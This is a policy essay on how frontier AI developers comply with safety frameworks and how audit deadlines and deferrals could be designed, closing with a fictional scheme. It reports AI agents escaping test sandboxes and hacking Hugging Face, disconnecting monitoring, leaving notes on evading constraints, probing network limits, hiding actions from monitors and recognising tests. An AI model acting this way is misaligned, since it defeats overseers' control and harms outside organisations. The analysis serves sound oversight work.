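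OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if the model could also work on its own over long periods. Gallagher notes that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that ability. If so, the company might never have to apply the safeguards, because it could never be sure that a model had the ability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

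OpenAI did take other precautions. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the company had held back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, and had reserved the most sensitive uses for vetted security professionals. These limits guard against misuse by customers, whereas the disputed safeguards were meant to guard against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI had that kind of failure five months later with experimental models.

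The complaint against Google concerns Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said Google had run further safety tests before launch.

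A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. That would mean the public used the new model for seven days while Google pointed to the previous model's evaluation. If Google did run the further tests, it failed mainly on disclosure.

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an unusually clear rule. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control is arguably a greater danger with models that act on their own, as coding models increasingly do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. That may be a coincidence, but it is also what we would expect from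 a company that adjusted its model until it passed.

All three complaints rest mainly on the Midas Project's reading of public documents, and no regulator appears to have ruled on any of them. Still, none of the companies denied making the promise or releasing the model. Each argued that its promise required nothing more for that model. Computer makers did something similar when they left faulty features out of a security evaluation, but AI developers decide for themselves what their promises cover, and can do so after the release.

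### A hack that the law did not cover

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the AI escaped from an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Anthropic also said in July that its models had broken out of test environments and got into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

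Under SB 53, the dangers a framework must address include models that evade their developer's control. Yet Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident. This may be partly because the law concentrates on duties at deployment (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*), and these models were still in testing. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Pho that the veto was a mistake.

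A developer could therefore have met every SB 53 deadline and still suffered this failure. Guidelight AI Standards studied whether five developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI) were ready for such a case. Most had not published or demonstrated a comprehensive plan for containing a rogue model, according to a short summary by Cobo, a digital wallet company.

In August OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. OpenAI may have sincerely changed its mind, but it was already promising to do more of this work, and a legal duty would impose the same cost on its rivals. Companies that complied early in other industries lobbied for strict rules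 for much the same reason.

### What the authorities have done

State attorneys general moved faster than the new AI laws. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent on 4 August, cited press reports that OpenAI had missed warning signs in earlier tests, in which monitoring systems were disconnected and one agent left notes on how others could free themselves from the company's constraints. The letter said OpenAI might have violated state and federal laws, including consumer-protection law.

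California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He told an industry conference that month that his team was looking closely at Anthropic too (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). His office had earlier announced plans to hire an AI expert and technical investigators (Hirst and Hossain, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*).

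On November 12, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now runs Musk's AI business, to halt further development (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Four days later the state sued OpenAI, alleging that it broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how safely it tested its models. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators detailed information.

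OpenAI responded that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. According to the article, the 80 cases are OpenAI's own count of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

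The state based its two claims on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, not on SB 53. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by the four groups, also relies on unfair-competition law. That law covers misleading statements, so the state can argue that OpenAI called its tests secure when they were not, whether or not the hack counts as an incident under SB 53. The penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends heavily on how many violations the court finds. The state is also asking for court orders and for any profits from the alleged misconduct.

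If the state wins, publishing a safety policy and then ignoring it will become a legal risk, which should discourage paper compliance. The ruling could also lead other developers to publish less.

The European Commission appears not to have announced a fine against any frontier developer by early December 2026. Its officials prefer to begin with private dialogue, so they may be pursuing cases that are not public.

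The federal government has again chosen to accept a voluntary promise from AI developers. At the end of September, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed a White House accord that commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### Where developers have changed what they do

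The best evidence of substantive compliance would be a developer accepting a disadvantage because its framework required it. For example, it might delay a release, add safeguards that inconvenience customers, spend more on security or let outsiders test a model before launch.

The evidence is strongest for added safeguards. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra protections after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, as Bengio and colleagues reported. The Future of Life Institute gives examples:

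- Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under a stricter tier of its policy.
- OpenAI treated GPT-5 as high risk for biological and chemical weapons, and added real-time monitoring and action against offending accounts.
- Google increased its testing and sped up its safeguards after Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning on cyberattacks.

In these cases the if-then rules seem to have worked as intended. Most of the frameworks were still voluntary, and neither California nor the Commission could yet penalise anyone. Upcoming legal deadlines may have encouraged the companies to follow them, but fear of lawsuits and of a disaster would have done the same.

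Developers have also restricted some releases. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that in June 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners and launched Claude Fable 5 for wider use with added cybersecurity and biological safeguards. Turning customers away means giving up revenue, so it is better evidence of substantive compliance than a new policy document. Outsiders still can't tell whether the safety framework, commercial caution or pressure from officials led to the restrictions.

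There is much less evidence on security spending. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI said it was "investing significantly more" to intervene faster when models misbehave and was building more isolated test environments, but the article gives no figure. The timing also resembles that of the defence contractor that introduced multifactor authentication during its audit. OpenAI could apparently have done at least some of this work before SB 53 took effect, but did it after being caught.

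Outside testing is the hardest to judge. OpenAI has published independent reports on the July incident, but developers usually decide what outsiders may examine and when. There is no public record of how often developers have used the Code's exceptions to skip an outside test. The public also rarely learns of delayed releases, because companies seldom announce that they are holding a model back.

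Comparisons between companies have the same problem. The count of more than 80 cases of lost control became public only because OpenAI gave it to the attorney general's office, which then sued. No comparable count exists for Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. A developer with a shorter list might contain its models better than OpenAI does, or it might not have looked as hard.

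## What deadline and waiver rules would suit frontier AI standards?

Outsiders know little about an AI developer's safety practices beyond what it chooses to publish, and an independent audit is the usual remedy. California's SB 53 doesn't require one. A legislature that required audits would have to choose a start date and decide whether any developer could comply late.

The most workable design probably has a fixed date for the first audit, an earlier deadline for developers to book an auditor, and short, public deferrals that come with limits on the model. After the first audit, each important new model should require another. This design combines parts of three positions that would each work badly alone.

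### A fixed date with no waivers

Firms prepare for a deadline they believe in, and they have little reason to doubt one if the regulator never grants waivers. Frontier developers also lack the usual excuse that compliance costs too much. The head of a five-person defence contractor could fairly complain about a bill of nearly $200,000, but the companies in the stricter tier of California's law have revenues above $500 million. If the regulator barred one of them for missing the deadline, most of its customers could switch to a rival's model.

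The weakness of this position is that a firm date does not improve the standard. Computer security has had standards and tests for decades, and Stewart Baker's case study for Microsoft, *Cybersecurity Standards and Testing*, calls the result "at best a partial success". Baker thinks testing against standards is still the closest thing to an answer, though not a very good one. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which draws on Baker and experts in seven other fields, adds that early design choices carry the "DNA" of the moment they were made and are hard for later officials to undo.

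The Orange Book never suited civilian buyers, as Schneier (2001) pointed out in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*. Under its successor, the Common Criteria, vendors still wrote design documents after they had built the product, according to *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a practitioner's recollections. A stricter deadline would have produced the same documents sooner.

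The EU and California decide which frontier AI models to cover by counting the operations used in training. This measure may already be dated, because it made most sense when developers improved models mainly by training them for longer on more chips. A legislature that sets a fixed start date for a standard should therefore also set a date for revising it.

A rule with no waivers is hard to keep when an unforeseen problem arises, such as the only suitable auditor closing. A regulator that can't lawfully grant a deferral may then quietly stop enforcing the rule, and the public would not learn who had benefited.

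### A date that waits for standards and evaluators

The opposite view is that the duty should start only once the standard is settled and there are enough evaluators to check compliance. NIST once delayed an encryption requirement because its own standard was unfinished, and vendors still believed its later dates.

AI auditing is still developing. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for independent audits, grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence they justify. At level 1, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, they see more non-public information and look at risks across the whole company. Only at level 4 could they rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so if a law required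 auditors to rule out such deception today, none could do it.

Evaluators are also short of time. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that some testers said they were getting far less time to study models before release, while computing costs were rising and the models' abilities were becoming harder to measure.

But waiting may not end the shortage. Audit firms are slow to hire without a date to plan for, and developers whose experts help write the standard could gain time by drafting it slowly.

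With the assurance levels, a legislature can require now what auditors can already do. The proposal recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. A law could set a fixed date for each of these and wait to require the higher levels until someone has shown that they work. If legislators prefer a conditional date, they need a long-stop date, when the requirement takes effect whether or not the condition is met, and should expect many waiver requests just before it.

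### A duty that starts with the model

A fixed calendar deadline suits manufacturers whose products change little for years. AI developers replace their models within months, so their duty to comply could instead begin when a model reaches a specified capability or when the developer wants to release it. Firms would then have no industry-wide deadline to resist together, and a developer that wasn't ready would delay only its own model, just as a drug company with an incomplete application delays only its own drug.

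OpenAI already uses a trigger of this kind internally. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that Astra, a model in development, might have critical hacking abilities. From then on it required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an organised, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI accepted that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

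The US government also has a voluntary trigger. Under an executive order, national security agencies are building a classified test of models' hacking ability, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The government asks participating developers to hand over any model that meets the threshold for up to 30 days before its first release to trusted partners. The director of the NSA helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it.

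That arrangement shows the main difficulty, which is that somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed the line. AEI's *Can cybersecurity policy keep up with AI* relays questions about why the process is secret, why the NSA runs it instead of the government's AI standards centre, and how voluntary it is if officials can call out a company that declines to take part. If developers decide for themselves, they face pressure to declare that a model lacks the ability in question, as Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

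Computation is much easier to check than ability, but it's only a rough guide to danger. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, consider thresholds imperfect but necessary. They advise policymakers to make it possible to change what a threshold measures as well as its number.

Under a trigger rule, a firm that isn't ready will ask for a ruling that its model isn't covered, perhaps because the model is only an update, instead of a waiver. Such a ruling has the same effect as a waiver, so regulators should publish it with reasons, as they would a waiver. The trigger also needs a calendar date to determine which models are the first to be covered.

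### Which lessons from older industries carry over?

Deadlines are easier to enforce for frontier AI than they were for cars or railways. There are only a few large developers, so a regulator can know how far each has got without waiting for a survey. These companies can also afford the work, so a regulator has little reason to grant waivers on grounds of cost. But each company matters more, and Congress would find it as hard to shut out a leading AI developer as it did to let Airbus take Boeing's orders. The rule therefore needs a milder penalty than a ban for a firm that is late.

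It also helps that most frontier models run on computers the developer controls. The developer can change a model for all its customers at once or withdraw it, whereas a railway had to fit equipment to thousands of locomotives. Grandfathering is therefore much harder to justify than it was for products already in customers' hands, and a deferral can come with limits that take effect the same day. None of this applies to a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download. It can't recall them, so the audit has to come before publication, and a deferral should never allow the weights to be published.

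The remaining differences make the job harder.

Auditors can already check who is able to copy a model's weights, whether anyone answers alerts and whether staff follow the company's policy. It is much harder to establish whether a model could help to build a weapon, because there is no settled test for that. The first deadline should cover the things that auditors can check, and a later one should cover tests of what models can do, as methods improve.

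**Short-lived models.** A developer may have a new model by the time a four-month audit ends. The 16-month extension for the EU's high-risk rules could outlast several generations of models. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, plus extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also concluded from other industries that systems need retesting as they change. Deferrals have to be short too, or they will cover a model's whole life.

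The audit should come before a company's own staff start using a model widely. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a rule that starts at release would leave out the period when the worst known incident happened. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy the California and EU laws, covers released models and only some internal use. Any limits during a deferral should also apply inside the company.

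Foreign competition should be a question for the legislature when it sets the deadline, and never a ground for an individual waiver. In September 2026 President Trump agreed with President Xi of China to share information on AI dangers. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China, according to Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. A country can make foreign developers pass an audit before they sell there, but it can't easily audit what they do at home, so every domestic developer can cite foreign competition. If that argument justifies a waiver for one developer, it justifies waivers for all. OpenAI said in September that it would press for compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop. Such rules would weaken the argument.

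A regulator should be wary of excusing a model because it did well on a test, since the model may have recognised the test. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further work. The EU Code's exception for "similarly safe or safer" models calls for the same caution, because that judgement may rest partly on test results.

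### What stopping a model involves

A firm that misses a compliance deadline can keep operating under limits only if it can impose those limits. The best public evidence on this comes from OpenAI's pause in September 2026.

On 20 September OpenAI was training a model to find obscure information without access to the live internet. When its searches failed, the model probed the network restrictions, found a way through and sent a simple question about France to an outside chatbot. It then sent 18 more requests for help with its task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The monitoring system raised an alert and a person acknowledged it, but the run didn't stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky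 AI Model Work*.

OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. When that proved wrong, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the fix. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, presents the pause as part of a wider change in how the company controls models from training to release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on that document, the pause lasted 11 days and the new safety cases will slow releases. The danger rises again once employees start using a model, because it may reach the wider internet, company code and internal messages.

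OpenAI also built a central switch for stopping research jobs. Each job now needs permission from a system called Control Room before the model produces more output, and output ends within 35 seconds of a stop order. If Control Room fails, every job stops. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI could already take down its released models, which it runs in a more centralised way. Research jobs were harder to stop because they are scattered and their code keeps changing.

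A regulator could therefore require limits on a released model and expect them to work immediately. It could require the same limits on internal research, but only from a developer that had built something like Control Room, which OpenAI hadn't done when its model got out.

Stopping also sets a company back. OpenAI wrote in August, after an earlier two-week pause, that its stronger security had brought "great cost and delays" to research. Its monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it was watching. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary, reports OpenAI's argument that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI wants developers to prove their safeguards at each agreed threshold in a series, but has not specified the first threshold.

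The September pause is also the best argument against a rule that allows no deferrals. OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models, so an auditor booked for those weeks could have done little. A developer with a strict October deadline would have had a reason not to pause.

In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found a flaw OpenAI had missed, which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Incomplete logs can't show whether a company kept to a limit on its model, so an auditor should test the monitoring before relying on them.

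### A worked scheme

Suppose Larkfield's country passes a law requiring eight developers to get an outside audit at assurance level 2. The law itself sets all the dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | The government announces the duty and its dates |
| April to December 2028 | Auditors run pilot audits of volunteers, who face no penalty for problems they then fix |
| February 2029 | The regulator publishes the final audit method and a list of accredited auditors |
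| 31 March 2029 | Application date: each developer must have a signed contract with an auditor |
| 1 January 2030 | Binding date: no covered model may serve customers or a developer's wider staff without a completed audit |
| 30 June 2030 | The last possible deferral ends |

A developer can get a deferral only if it signed its contract by the application date. It must also show that the auditor is behind, or that it stopped work to deal with a danger. The regulator publishes the firm's name, the reason, the end date and the limits. A deferral lasts at most six months and the regulator can't renew it.

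#### The ready firm

Larkfield volunteers for a pilot in 2028. The auditor finds that several hundred employees can copy the model's weights and that nobody is on duty to answer alerts at night. Larkfield fixes both problems, and the regulator learns that its draft method did not include a check for night cover. Larkfield books its audit early, and the auditor finishes in July 2029. When Larkfield 4 is ready in February 2030, the auditor checks only what has changed, which takes a month. Larkfield has paid 100 million dollars for the work, the figure from the earlier example, and it will be watching how the regulator treats its rivals.

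#### The late firm

Denby, another fictional developer, signs its contract in the last week of March 2029. It is at the back of the queue, and the auditor won't finish until the end of March 2030. The regulator can't tell whether Denby delayed or was unlucky, but it doesn't have to, because the limits apply either way.

From 1 January, Denby may keep serving its existing customers with its current model. It can't sign up new customers, release a more capable model or give one to its wider staff. Its agents need a person's approval before they act on anyone else's systems. The auditor tests Denby's stop switch in the first week and reads its logs every month.

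Under the three-cost model, the limits deter delay only if they cost a firm more than it expects to save by waiting. Suppose Denby thinks there is a 40% chance that the legislature will scrap the audit while the deferral lasts. If the work costs 100 million, putting it off saves an expected 40 million, so the limits must cost Denby more than that. Three months of limits at 20 million a month would cost 60 million, which is enough. At 5 million a month they would cost 15 million, and Denby would gain by being late.

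If Denby had not signed a contract by 31 March, it could not have had a deferral and would have had to withdraw its model on 1 January. That penalty is severe but fair, because signing was entirely within Denby's control.

#### The firm with only documents

Osgood books in good time. It has a well-written safety framework and a rule that only 30 people may copy its model weights, but nobody enforces the rule, and 400 accounts still have access.

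At assurance level 1, where the auditor relies largely on what the company provides, Osgood might well pass. At level 2, the auditor asks for the access records, interviews the staff who administer them, and finds the 400 accounts. Because the auditor finished on time, Osgood doesn't qualify for a deferral. It has until 1 January to cut the access and have the auditor confirm it. The auditor returns unannounced in the spring to check that the access hasn't been restored.

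Osgood's model is a harder problem, because it might behave well whenever it recognises a test. The auditor can compare the test results with records of the model's real work, but a model that behaves badly only in rare circumstances may leave no evidence in those records. The scheme can expose false documents much more reliably than it can expose a deceptive model.

### Where the scheme could fail

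The first danger is a queue for audits. Suppose the country has three audit teams that each handle one developer at a time, starting on 1 April 2029.

| Length of one audit | Developers finished by 1 January 2030 | Developers finished by 30 June 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Five months | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Six months | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

If each audit takes one month longer than planned, most of the industry needs a deferral. If it takes two months longer, two developers are still waiting when the deferrals run out. The regulator would then have to shut down two companies that had done everything asked of them, and it probably wouldn't. The pilots are therefore most useful for timing an audit. If the pilot audits take six months, the legislature should move the application date to the autumn of 2028, or pay for more teams, while it still can.

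Auditors would be busier after the first deadline than before it. Suppose the law requires a full audit every year, and each of the eight developers releases three new models a year, each needing a one-month review. Eight four-month audits and 24 one-month reviews would take 56 team-months a year. Three teams can supply only 36, so the country would need five. With only three, auditors could end up skimming reviews in 2031 even if all eight developers were certified in 2030, much as FDA reviewers seem to have done near their deadlines.

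Automated testing would help. A separate CSET report on US defence systems recommends that once a system meets its critical security controls, officials replace the remaining checklist with continuous automated attacks on it. Automation also makes it practical for a certificate to lapse when an assumption behind it stops being true, as *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes. Under such a rule, a certificate that relied on OpenAI's training models being unable to reach the internet would have lapsed on 20 September.

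Developers can also avoid reviews by calling a new model an update. The law could treat any update that greatly improves measured performance as a new model, but the developer usually measures performance first and can choose which results to publish. Auditors would therefore need access to internal results, and employees who report mislabeled models would need legal protection.

Auditors have interests too, and a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts that make it harder to shop around, and letting a government-backed body revoke an auditor's accreditation. With only three audit teams in the country, though, the regulator would hesitate to disqualify one, because the queue would grow by half. It may need to train a government team, if only so that it can disqualify a private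 one without lengthening the queue.

RAND, the research organisation, studied rules for nuclear, chemical and health care companies and found that compliance depends on enforcement and capable institutions as well as clear requirements and checks. This scheme depends on the 30 June 2030 deadline being enforced. If Denby and Osgood have not finished by then, ministers will hear that a foreign rival is about to overtake them, and Larkfield may be the only company arguing for the date. The published limits and monthly reports would at least let the legislature see which developers had tried to meet the deadline.
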